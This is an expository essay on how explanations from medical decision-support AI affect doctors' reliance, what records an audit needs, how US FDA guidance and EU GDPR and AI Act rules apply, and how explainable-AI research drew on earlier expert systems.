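Suppose a program advises a doctor on 100 cases and is right in 80 of them. Without explanations, she accepts 64 of the 80 correct recommendations and 8 of the 20 wrong ones. The hospital then tries two kinds of explanation. One is fluent and makes all advice more convincing. The other lets her see whether the advice fits the patient, so it persuades her only when the advice is correct.

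| | No explanation | Fluent explanation | Checkable explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted (of 80) | 64 | 72 | 72 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| All advice accepted (of 100) | 72 | 88 | 80 |
| Correct advice accepted or wrong advice rejected (of 100) | 76 | 76 | 84 |

The fluent explanation raised the number of recommendations the doctor accepted from 72 to 88, but it did not improve appropriate reliance, because the doctor followed 8 more correct recommendations and 8 more wrong ones. A researcher who measured only acceptance would still recommend the fluent explanation. In general, if an explanation leads someone to accept *x* more correct recommendations and *y* more wrong ones, the number of appropriate responses changes by *x* − *y*.

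The total in the last row can mislead too. If the doctor had accepted all the program's advice without reading it, she would have scored 80, better than her 76 without explanations. When a program is usually right, blind trust can look good on average, so a hospital needs separate figures for correct and wrong advice. It also needs to know how serious the errors are, because 8 fatal doses would outweigh many small improvements. And a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis may not have found the right one.

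People can also trust a program too little. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports 1,300 assessments in which clinicians diagnosed an image of the ear, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their diagnosis. They first disagreed with the AI in 499 cases. They accepted its recommendation in 395 of these and were right in 379. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in only 33. Professors of otology rejected the advice more often than junior doctors did, but they too were wrong in most of the cases where they rejected it.

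Across all 1,300 assessments, the clinicians corrected 384 of their errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46 cases, they had initially agreed with the AI, so they moved away from correct advice. The acceptance rate of 79 per cent does not measure how often diagnoses changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

Measuring acceptance also misses doctors who adapt the advice instead of taking or refusing it. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care physicians six hard cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and asked them to decide on fluids and on drugs that raise blood pressure. Five experts had rated every possible treatment plan beforehand. The AI was a prediction model trained on hospital records. A physician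 who always followed its single recommendation in these cases would have chosen an optimal plan only 31.8 per cent of the time.

Physicians who saw that recommendation chose an optimal plan 56.3 per cent of the time, compared with 47.1 per cent for physicians without AI (a difference that could be due to chance). They often picked a plan one step away from the AI's, such as the same drugs with a different amount of fluid. When the AI's advice was poor, these neighbouring plans were optimal far more often than plans further away. The physicians still relied on the AI somewhat too much. They chose its exact plan more often than they would have without it, and this increase was not significantly smaller when the plan was poor.

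Physicians made optimal plans 47.9 per cent of the time with a list of options to consider and 42.9 per cent with a list of options to avoid, although the researchers had expected these gentler forms of advice to protect the physicians' own reasoning. Some physicians were frustrated by getting opposing options with similar confidence. A few who had seen the single recommendation wrote that it made them think harder about the patient.

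### What happens when the advice is wrong on purpose

A good program makes too few mistakes for a small study to show how doctors react to them, so researchers often add some on purpose. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested score for how suspicious it looked. The radiologists believed the scores came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first 10 scores were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

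Inexperienced radiologists scored 79.7 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists scored 82.3 and 45.5 per cent correctly. These results show how strongly a bare suggestion can sway a specialist, but they can't be used to predict how many errors would occur in a clinic, where a product that was wrong on 12 of 40 mammograms would probably not stay in use for long.

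In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians who are shown predictions from a biased AI, as Bihorac (2026) recounts in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*. The study asked 457 clinicians in 13 American states to judge cases of acute respiratory failure. When they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI, their accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below what they had achieved alone. Highlighting the areas of the chest X-ray that the model had used did little to restore it.

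Highlighting may fail because it shows which part of an image influenced a model but not why that part matters, so the clinician still has to read the X-ray. It also seems to add little to accurate advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5 per cent when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced it. The second increase was too small to distinguish from chance, and the neurosurgeons had already looked at the scans twice by then.

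### Trials with language models

A language model can give its reasons in words, which a doctor can compare with the patient's notes. Most early trials tested access to a model as a whole, so they couldn't separate the effect of its reasons from that of its answers. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Those who could use a language model had a median score of 76 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74 for those with only their usual resources. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so those with access made little use of good advice. Mitchell (2025) reports in *Better Together* that, in a later trial of patient-care tasks, physicians with a chatbot did better than those without one and spent longer on their cases.

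Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, compared different forms of explanation. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and a scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, now an old model, in one of three forms: a brief answer with little or no reasoning, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

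| | Brief answer | Ranked list | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy (first choice) | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Followed a correct diagnosis with correct reasons | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis with wrong reasons | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Only the step-by-step group did clearly better than the group without AI. It also outperformed the brief-answer group by 7.2 points. This is some of the better evidence that explanations can improve medical decisions. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists notice when the model was wrong.

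The last row of the table supports that account only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the ranked list. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a brief answer. The model was right in one more case out of 20 when it reasoned step by step, so that group got slightly better advice. When the researchers kept only the cases where all three versions were right or all three were wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. However, this comparison left out the cases in which the form of the output mattered most, and another analysis that adjusted for the model's errors still favoured the reasoning. The benefit may be real, but it is less certain than the 12.2-point difference makes it look, and its cause is unclear.

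It also made little difference whether the reasons were correct. When the model gave the right diagnosis with faulty step-by-step reasoning, radiologists followed it 94.0 per cent of the time, slightly more often than when the reasoning was sound. They may have recognised the diagnosis from the scan and so checked the model's answer rather than its explanation.

The ranked list did worst at protecting radiologists from errors, although doctors are trained to think in such lists. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options seems complete, so people stop searching for others.

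Training doctors to question the output doesn't remove the problem. Bihorac describes a trial in Lahore, Pakistan, by Qazi and colleagues, in which all 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate an AI's answers. Each worked through six written cases and could consult the AI. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the AI's suggestions. This group averaged 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the group with accurate advice. Everyone had taken the course, so the physicians might have done even worse without it.

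AI explanations have more influence on people without medical training. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports on a study of nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, who used an AI tool for skin conditions that gave plain-language explanations. A persuasive explanation made laypeople more likely to trust the tool whether it was right or wrong. The effect was much weaker, but still present, in people with clinical training. An explanation may therefore be unsafe to show patients even if it is safe to show doctors.

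Doctors no longer seem to discount advice because a machine wrote it. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists. They also adopted the recommendations at nearly identical rates, whichever source they believed the advice came from. In 1981, Teach and Shortliffe had worried about getting doctors to accept such advice at all. But equal adoption is good only if the AI's advice is as good as the specialists'. Doctors who followed good and bad advice alike would produce the same result, so a hospital can't tell from this study whether its staff would catch an error.

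Doctors may behave differently in practice than in an experiment. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials of language models have used written cases or structured tasks instead of live consultations. One trial in real care, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for signs that specialists were copying a chatbot's assessments. The researchers trained a classifier to tell notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who didn't, and it did little better than guessing. They call this compelling evidence against direct copying. It makes wholesale copying unlikely, but a few copied errors among many ordinary notes would be hard to detect this way. The same result also means that the chatbot did not detectably improve the doctors' decisions.

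Doctors also don't always use the tool they are given, which makes its effect harder to measure. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) compared how 101 attending physicians handled real referral questions with and without AI help, and reported that the help reduced harm. Some of those assigned to use the AI never opened it. Leaving them out would better show what the tool does for doctors who use it, but those doctors may also be more careful or more comfortable with computers, which would make the tool look better than it is.

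### When an explanation makes an error cheap to spot

In one of the Lahore cases, a 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that worsened during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease in which the immune system disrupts the signals from nerves to muscles. The AI suggested ALS, a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement, and supported this with an electrical muscle test result that the physicians had never been given.

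Given only the answer "ALS", a physician would have had to work through the whole diagnosis again. The explanation contained a false statement that anyone could catch by checking a few lines of notes. Explanations are most likely to help when they turn a hard judgement into a quick comparison with something the reader already has or knows. For example, a trace that shows the date of a blood test helps a doctor who knows that the patient has since received fluids. The readable pneumonia model helped doctors in the same way because they knew that asthma is dangerous.

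The time a check takes matters because most checks find nothing. Suppose a doctor receives 100 recommendations with citations, of which 5 are wrong. If each citation quotes the sentence that should support the recommendation, and reading it takes 20 seconds, she can check all 100 in 33 minutes, or about 7 minutes for each error found. If she has to search a guideline for 5 minutes each time, checking them takes more than 8 hours, or 100 minutes per error, and few doctors would do that for long. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, cites evidence that people defer to an AI more readily when its output is harder to verify. It also cites evidence that explanations don't consistently reduce over-reliance and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

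The evidence that quick checks lead to better decisions is still indirect. The trials above compared kinds of advice and explanation, not how long they took to check, and in Lahore the planted errors lowered the physicians' scores even though at least one error was easy to find. Some people may need a prompt to check. In a 2026 trial with 70 clinicians, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had the clinician and the AI assess each case independently, then had the AI compare the two assessments. Such a comparison can direct the doctor to points of disagreement, where a few minutes of checking are most likely to be worthwhile, but it doesn't help when the doctor and the AI have made the same mistake.

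## The records an audit needs and what the law requires

When a doctor and a program make the same mistake, nobody at the bedside notices, and the first person to look closely may be an auditor a year later. By then the doctor has probably forgotten the case and the vendor may have changed the program, so the auditor has to rely mostly on records saved at the time.

### One disputed dose

Suppose the 81-year-old woman with poor kidney function received the 500 milligrams every 12 hours that the hospital's program recommended. Her infection came back, and she complains that the dose was too low. To reconstruct the recommendation, an auditor needs six records:

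1. **The input.** This includes the kidney clearance of 24, the time of the blood test and anything the doctor typed. The time matters because the test came before she received fluids.
2. **The version.** The auditor needs the text of rule 112 as it stood that day, or the exact model and its settings. As with MYCIN's RULE184, a rule number isn't enough.
3. **The instructions.** Vendors give language models standing instructions that users don't see. Their wording matters, as Zhang and colleagues found when they reworded their request for quotes from medical guidelines.
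4. **The documents.** The auditor needs the date of the collection and every passage the search returned, including those the answer didn't cite.
5. **The output.** This means the whole answer as the doctor saw it, with any warnings.
6. **The response.** The hospital should record whether the doctor followed the advice, what she ordered and why.

These records help an auditor distinguish faults that would otherwise look alike. If the program applied rule 112 correctly to an old blood test, the hospital should ask why nobody repeated the test. If the search returned the current drug label but the answer relied on last year's, the fault is in how the model used its sources. And if the program recommended a full first dose that the doctor left out, changing the program won't help.

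How many of the six an auditor can get depends on the kind of system:

| Record | Rule-based program run by the hospital | Search-based tool run by a vendor | Language model run by a vendor, without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Findings and times | Question and patient details | Whole conversation |
| Version | Copy of the rules | Versions of the model and the search program, if the vendor discloses them | Often only a product name |
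| Instructions | None apart from the rules | Usually hidden | Usually hidden, apart from the hospital's own |
| Documents | Source of each rule, if somebody recorded it | Cited passages, but seldom the rest | None for the particular answer |
| Output | Advice and trace | Answer and citations | Answer, sometimes with a summary of the reasoning |
| Response | Patient's chart | Patient's chart | Patient's chart |

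The rule-based program is the best of the three for an audit, but only if the hospital keeps old versions of the rules, which XPLAIN, for example, discarded. With the other two systems, the hospital can save every question and answer itself, but it needs the vendor to supply the hidden instructions, the exact version of the system and the passages that the answer didn't cite.

### Why running it again may not settle the matter

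An auditor with an incomplete record may replay the same input to see whether the system gives the same advice. This works for rule 112 if the hospital has kept the old rules. It is much less reliable with a language model, whose answers can vary by chance. The least consistent model that Bolla and colleagues tested gave its usual answer 73 per cent of the time, so two independent runs would both give that answer only about 53 per cent of the time. A different answer on replay is therefore poor evidence that someone falsified the record.

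Turning off the random choice of words makes the runs more alike but may not make them identical. Vendors process different customers' requests together in batches, and the size of a batch can slightly change the rounding in the model's calculations, which occasionally changes a word in the output.

An auditor can run a case repeatedly to estimate how often the system gives the disputed answer. If the system gives it with probability *p*, the chance of never seeing it in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. An auditor who doesn't see the answer in 100 runs can be 95 per cent confident only that the system gives it less than about 3 per cent of the time, so the doctor may still have received it.

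The vendor may also have updated the system without telling anyone. OpenEvidence introduced new models in September 2026, for example, so a replay after that could have tested a different product from the one a doctor used in August. Comparing scores over time is a weak way to detect an update. In the guideline study, claude-opus-5's score varied by about six points between runs with the same instructions, so a similar difference between two months might reflect an update or just variation between runs.

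Document collections change too. A publisher may replace a guideline at the same web address, so a link saved last year may now lead to different text from what the system used. The record should contain the passage itself, with its date.

Finally, a vendor may have kept everything the auditor needs but refuse to release it, claiming it is a trade secret. A hospital has the most influence before it buys the tool, when it can require the vendor to keep old versions and show them to an auditor in confidence.

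Saving the six records at the time avoids most of these difficulties, but the records contain private medical information, which the hospital has to protect for as long as it keeps them. The hospital should also keep its own copy, because a vendor under investigation could alter a log that nobody else has.

### Auditing one case and auditing many

A full record of one case can show why the program recommended a dose and whether the doctor had grounds to follow it, but not how often the program is wrong. Counting complaints doesn't show that either, because ten complaints in a year might mean ten errors or a thousand errors that mostly did no visible harm.

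Case audits also tend to miss advice the system should have given but didn't. The FDA distinguishes errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the system didn't prompt them. If the program had failed to warn about another patient's kidneys, no one would have had a recommendation to dispute. Hindsight is also a problem, because an auditor who knows the infection came back may judge a reasonable dose too harshly.

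To measure performance, an auditor takes a sample of cases, decides what the right advice would have been and counts the errors. Problems can go unnoticed at each step. For example, the sample may be too small to contain a rare error. By the formula above, an auditor who checks 300 random recommendations and finds none dangerous can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of dangerous recommendations is below about 1 per cent. In a hospital that issues 50,000 recommendations a year, that still allows for up to 500 dangerous ones.

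An average can also hide a group of patients for whom the program works badly. A program that is right for 960 of 1,000 patients could be right for 931 of the 950 with healthy kidneys (98 per cent) but only 29 of the 50 with failing kidneys (58 per cent), the group the woman belongs to. If the auditor takes doctors' usual decisions as the right answer, as the agreement studies of Watson for Oncology did, the audit will miss errors that the doctors share with the program.

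Even a perfect performance audit would not establish whether this woman's dose was right. The two kinds of audit work best together, because an auditor can learn from a single case what to count. For example, her blood test was out of date by the time the program used it, so the auditor can search the hospital's records for every patient who received fluids between their blood test and the program's recommendation, to see whether hers was an isolated case.

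### When American law relies on the doctor's own review

American law leaves part of the checking to the professional. The 21st Century Cures Act, the 2016 statute that exempts some decision-support software from device regulation, sets four conditions. If the software meets them all, its maker can sell it without the FDA's clearance. In outline, these are the conditions as the agency explains them in guidance dated 29 January 2026:

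1. The software does not analyse medical images, raw signals from laboratory tests or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It works from medical information, such as a test result or a guideline.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional. Software that advises patients remains a device.
4. Its maker intends it to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they rely mainly on their own judgement.

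A single kidney result counts as medical information, so the antibiotic program could meet the first two conditions. Continuous readings from a glucose monitor would count as a pattern, so a program that analysed them would be a device.

For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that makers identify the intended users and patients, the inputs and their required quality, and the data and studies behind the algorithm. The output should also identify missing or unexpected inputs. These recommendations apply even if the software is complex or proprietary. But the agency doesn't ask for a trace of each recommendation. A plain-language summary of the general approach and an account of how the logic applied to the patient may be enough. A tool built on a language model could perhaps meet this standard with good sources and documentation, even without proof that its stated reasons produced its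 answer.

The FDA considers software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to fail the fourth condition, because the professional probably won't have time to review anything. It also expects time pressure to worsen automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. The same dosing program might therefore be exempt when used for a stable patient but regulated as a device when used for one in septic shock.

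The FDA's policy has moved back and forth. The agency once planned to tolerate some low-risk software even if the professional couldn't evaluate the basis for its advice. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) wrote that the FDA's 2022 guidance had made the boundaries of this policy "more nebulous". That guidance also treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation rather than a list of options. According to Covington, critics including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee argued that the FDA had added conditions the statute arguably didn't contain and was holding back useful software.

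In January 2026 the FDA kept its view that software giving a specific directive fails the third condition. But it now doesn't intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies. For example, a program could recommend a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Another example is a program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble, though the exception doesn't cover predictions for the next 24 hours.

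Lawyers disagree about how much this changed. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates "incremental" in its subtitle. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, consider them more than minor and think it unusual that the FDA didn't ask for public comment first. The FDA's commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The change is small for a program that lists options, which could already qualify. But it may determine whether the maker needs clearance for a tool that gives a single answer, as language models often do.

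Vendors can't rely completely on the new policy. The guidance doesn't bind anyone, the FDA could resume enforcement, and the FDA replaced the first 2026 version of the guidance after 23 days.

Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* argues that the guidance considers what tools are for and not how they work. That is mostly true, although the fourth condition requires makers to describe the basis for the advice. The greater weakness is that this condition covers only whether the software is meant to let doctors review that basis, and the experiments with wrong advice give reason to doubt that they will. The FDA partly meets this objection by excluding urgent decisions from the exemption and suggesting that some developers test whether users can review the basis in practice. But none of the four conditions requires the software to keep a log, so an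 auditor of an exempt tool may have little to examine.

### What a European can demand after an automated decision

In the European Union, people refused a service because of an automated assessment have a right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, known in court as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The agency sent CK a score and said it had given certain facts about her equal weight. According to the Vienna court that heard her case, this information made her credit standing look very good, the opposite of what the agency had told the phone company.

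The court appointed an expert, who listed what the agency would have to disclose:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth and address
- the mathematical formula
- the value it had given her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value
- scores from the same calculation for the six months before and after hers.

With the first four, CK could have worked out her own score. The last would have helped her check whether the agency had used this formula or had produced it for the lawsuit.

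The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how much of this the GDPR required. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the CJEU confirmed that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this right, because most people couldn't follow them. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. They also ruled that a company can't use a calculation's complexity as a reason not to explain it.

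The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation. The agency had to account for any difference between the score it showed CK and the assessment that lost her the contract.

But a short explanation is hard to check. If the agency told CK that two more years at the same address would have changed the result, she couldn't tell whether this was true. The CJEU partly addressed this problem by ruling that a company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data-protection authority or a court, which can examine it and decide how much the person may see. The judges also rejected an Austrian law that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

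This division is sensible, but it depends on the person's persistence. An Austrian court found in CK's favour in October 2019, and more than five years later she was still trying to have that decision enforced.

The right also covers only decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under an earlier ruling, a score can count as such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. The right probably doesn't apply when a doctor weighs a recommended dose against her own findings, but the case is less clear when a doctor approves every dose without reading it. The rules may also change, as Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* reported in July 2026 that a separate law amending the GDPR was awaiting final approval.

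### The AI Act's duties and their dates

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires makers of "high-risk" systems to provide for some of the records an auditor needs, but these duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Enforcing the duties without standards would have raised costs and left makers guessing, but the delay means that people wait longer for the protection. These are the dates as of December 2026:

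| Duty | Uses listed in Annex III | Products covered by Annex I |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic logs (Article 12) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Information that lets the organisation using a system interpret its output (Article 13) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Explanation for the person affected (Article 86) | Not postponed, but unclear before 2 December 2027 | Does not apply |

Annex III includes credit scoring, emergency triage of patients and tools that help judges research the law. A research tool for lawyers in private practice is generally not on the list. Annex I covers regulated products, and Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* confirms that medical devices are still among them. The Act can also cover older, rule-based programs, and the amended version names expert systems among the technologies for which assessment bodies can seek approval.

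Article 12 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, requires a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. For most systems, the Act doesn't specify which events to record. appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping* recommends logging inputs, outputs, times, expected outputs and any changes the user makes. An auditor of a search-based tool would also want the hidden instructions and the retrieved passages.

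*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and model versions are not enough, because many failures come from how people and systems work together. For example, nobody may be sure who was supposed to check an answer. In the antibiotic case, a log might show that the doctor approved the dose but not whether she noticed the date of the blood test. The criticism is fair, though recording more of what doctors do would add work and subject them to more monitoring. Article 12 requires logging "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system", which leaves room to ask for more where the risk justifies it.

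The Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping these logs, unless other law requires something different. Someone investigating the woman's dose a year later might find that the log had already been legally deleted.

The exemption for older systems is a larger gap. A maker that puts a high-risk system on the market before the duties begin can generally keep selling the same model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Other systems could stay exempt indefinitely if nobody updates them, though a vendor that often replaces its language model may lose the exemption.

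The July regulation also strengthened the Commission's AI Office, which can order companies to give access to their systems, explain them and retain documents. This power mainly covers systems built by the same company or group that developed the underlying general-purpose model, so a medical start-up using another firm's model would normally answer to national authorities instead.

AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* lets a person ask the organisation that made a decision to explain the AI's role in it and the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that rest on the output of a high-risk system in Annex III and seriously affect the person. Article 86 is outside the postponed part of the Act, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that define which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before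 then.

AlgoSoc has published an argument that Article 86 may have little practical effect, because it covers only high-risk systems and doesn't apply where the GDPR already provides a similar right. However, the GDPR right applies only to decisions made solely by a machine, while Article 86 covers decisions that people make based on a machine's output. A bank therefore couldn't avoid explaining a refusal by having an employee approve it.

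The woman with the disputed dose could not use Article 86 if the program is high-risk only as a medical device. She could still ask the hospital for the personal data it holds about her, including the kidney result and, if the hospital kept it, the time of the test.

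## What the explainable-AI debate took from these systems

CK's credit agency could have explained her score because it came from a formula with a limited number of factors. A neural network also computes a formula, but one with so many numbers that nobody can usefully read it. Research on explaining such programs became known as explainable AI, or XAI. The name spread through a programme at DARPA, the agency that funds advanced research for the American military.

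### DARPA's programme

DARPA announced its explainable-AI programme in 2016 and started it in May 2017. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe its aim as helping users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The intended users were people who depend on a system's output, such as intelligence analysts deciding which alerts to pursue. DARPA listed medicine and law among the fields that needed explanations, but its test problems were military. They involved finding events of interest in video and other data, and directing autonomous vehicles.

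Gunning and Aha thought there seemed to be "an inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. Their chart of this tension put deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, at the accurate end and decision trees at the explainable end. They called the chart "notional", and it was not based on measurements.

Eleven teams tried to get more of both. Some altered neural networks so that their internal parts matched concepts a person could name. Such a system might identify an object as a bicycle and give its two wheels and handlebars as the reason. Other teams worked on learning methods that produce readable models. In a third approach, model induction, researchers vary the inputs to an unchanged network, record the outputs and fit a simpler model to the pattern, which serves as a post hoc explanation.

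The teams had to test their systems on people, with full explanations, partial explanations and none. They also had to test a conventional system that couldn't produce explanations. Comparing that system with the new one when its explanations are turned off shows whether making the system explainable reduced accuracy, and comparing the new system's results with and without explanations shows what the explanations add.

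By 2021, about 12,700 people had taken part in user studies. Turek reports in *Explainable AI (XAI)* that they preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved people's performance only on tasks hard enough for help to matter, and could get in the way if they took too much effort to interpret. Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong, and particularly valuable in unusual cases.

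That last finding is the most encouraging for medicine, where most experiments with deliberately wrong advice have found that it makes doctors less accurate. But Turek's summary gives no figures for it. About 10,800 of the participants did the studies unsupervised, many of them probably online, so the results may not apply to specialists making decisions in their own field.

One of the medical studies shows how hard it is to choose the right measure for judging explanations. A team at Rutgers University worked with GE Healthcare on a program that detects a collapsed lung on an X-ray. Each answer came with example images selected to teach radiologists how the program worked. Radiologists were better at predicting the program's answer than at predicting whether the patient had the condition. The examples had taught them about the program, but being able to predict its answer helps a patient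 only if the radiologist can also tell when that answer is wrong.

Another team used an explanation method to make an image classifier more accurate by checking whether the parts of an image behind a classification resembled the evidence the classifier had relied on in training. Accuracy rose from 82.3 to 85.0 per cent on bird images and from 87.5 to 88.9 per cent on aircraft. Explanation and accuracy can therefore improve together, although the network was no easier to understand afterwards.

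### How much came from the older systems

Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, listed six questions that users of AI have. The builders of expert systems had already worked on several of them:

| DARPA's question | Earlier counterpart |
|---|---|
| Why did you do that? | MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands |
| Why not something else? | MYCIN's search for whatever had blocked a rule |
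| When do you succeed? When do you fail? When can I trust you? | No command, only overall results such as MYCIN's blinded test |
| How do I correct an error? | TEIRESIAS |

The resemblance is weak evidence of influence, because anyone who takes advice from a machine might ask these questions. The overlap in people is better evidence. Clancey, who had analysed what MYCIN's rules left out, records in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research* that he belonged to the four-person group that advised DARPA's teams on the psychology of explanation. The group's long review, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), covers MYCIN, GUIDON and XPLAIN. It also discusses the belief, which Moore and Swartout had criticised in 1988, that a program can explain itself by recapping its own steps. Gunning and Aha make the same criticism of early AI systems in almost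 the same words as the review.

People outside the programme also used Swartout's work. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the philosopher London quotes Swartout's definition of a justification. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (Chari, Gruen and colleagues, 2020) takes several of its requirements for a good explanation from Swartout and Moore.

Citations suggest that the influence did not reach the researchers building the new methods. *Trends and Trajectories for Explainable, Accountable and Intelligible Systems* (Abdul, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2018) mapped 289 core papers on explanation and 12,412 papers that cited them, placing two core papers close together if many later papers cited both. Work on expert systems had influenced later research on explaining intelligent systems, but the fast-growing work on interpretable machine learning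 was "not well connected" to it. The map can't show whether someone used an old idea without citing it, and it was drawn too early to include the results of DARPA's programme.

Mueller and colleagues call the period from the early 1990s to the early 2010s an "Explainability Winter". Research continued on a few kinds of system, such as probability networks and programs that reason from past cases, but interest fell as expert systems declined. Mueller and colleagues predicted that builders of the new systems would have to relearn many of the old lessons. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020) similarly refers to lessons from expert systems "learnt (as well as forgotten)".

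Clancey (2019) recalled that explanation had been "an obvious design requirement" in the 1970s, and that his group had used MYCIN's explanations every day to improve its medical models. He complained that a popular map program couldn't show him how much time its change of route had saved, which he needed to know before trusting it again. He called such programs primitive beside the best expert systems of the 1970s, which is fair about their explanations but not about what they can do.

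The citation map supports the view of Clancey and his colleagues that the older work was neglected. They had spent their careers on that work and might be expected to see neglect, but the researchers who made the map had no such stake. The neglect also had a practical reason, since a neural network has no written rules or causes to print. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that even the simple explanations their field had judged inadequate by the early 1980s would be hard to get from one.

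### The lessons that came back

MYCIN's trace could show that it had applied the tetracycline rule, but not why the rule was right. A saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a neural network, shows the user even less. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) gives the example of a picture of a dog for which the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". A user who sees only the first map may well find it convincing, because it highlights the dog. Forty years after XPLAIN, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) wrote in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* that researchers still rarely distinguished explaining a judgement from justifying it.

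Explanations also depend on who receives them, as Wallis and Shortliffe recognised when they adjusted theirs to the user's expertise. Chari and colleagues make the same point about modern systems, which are used by doctors, patients and insurance coordinators. The coordinators, for example, may want to know whether a recommendation is biased. A model that is clear to one of these people may be useless to another, a difference that DARPA's chart left out by giving each kind of model a single position on a scale of explainability.

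The third lesson is to plan for explanation while building the system. XPLAIN preserved the reasons behind a program by recording them while writing it. Chari and colleagues likewise recommend designing explanation facilities early, since they may need information, such as the source of a fact, that the system would not otherwise store. Clancey thought explanation was "not just a module" that someone could add later. He pointed out that an explanation module would not have prevented the crashes of the Boeing 737 Max, which he blamed on failures in design, certification and training. A hospital that has bought a finished tool may only be able to add explanations afterwards, and it should expect less from them.

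### Rudin's case for readable models

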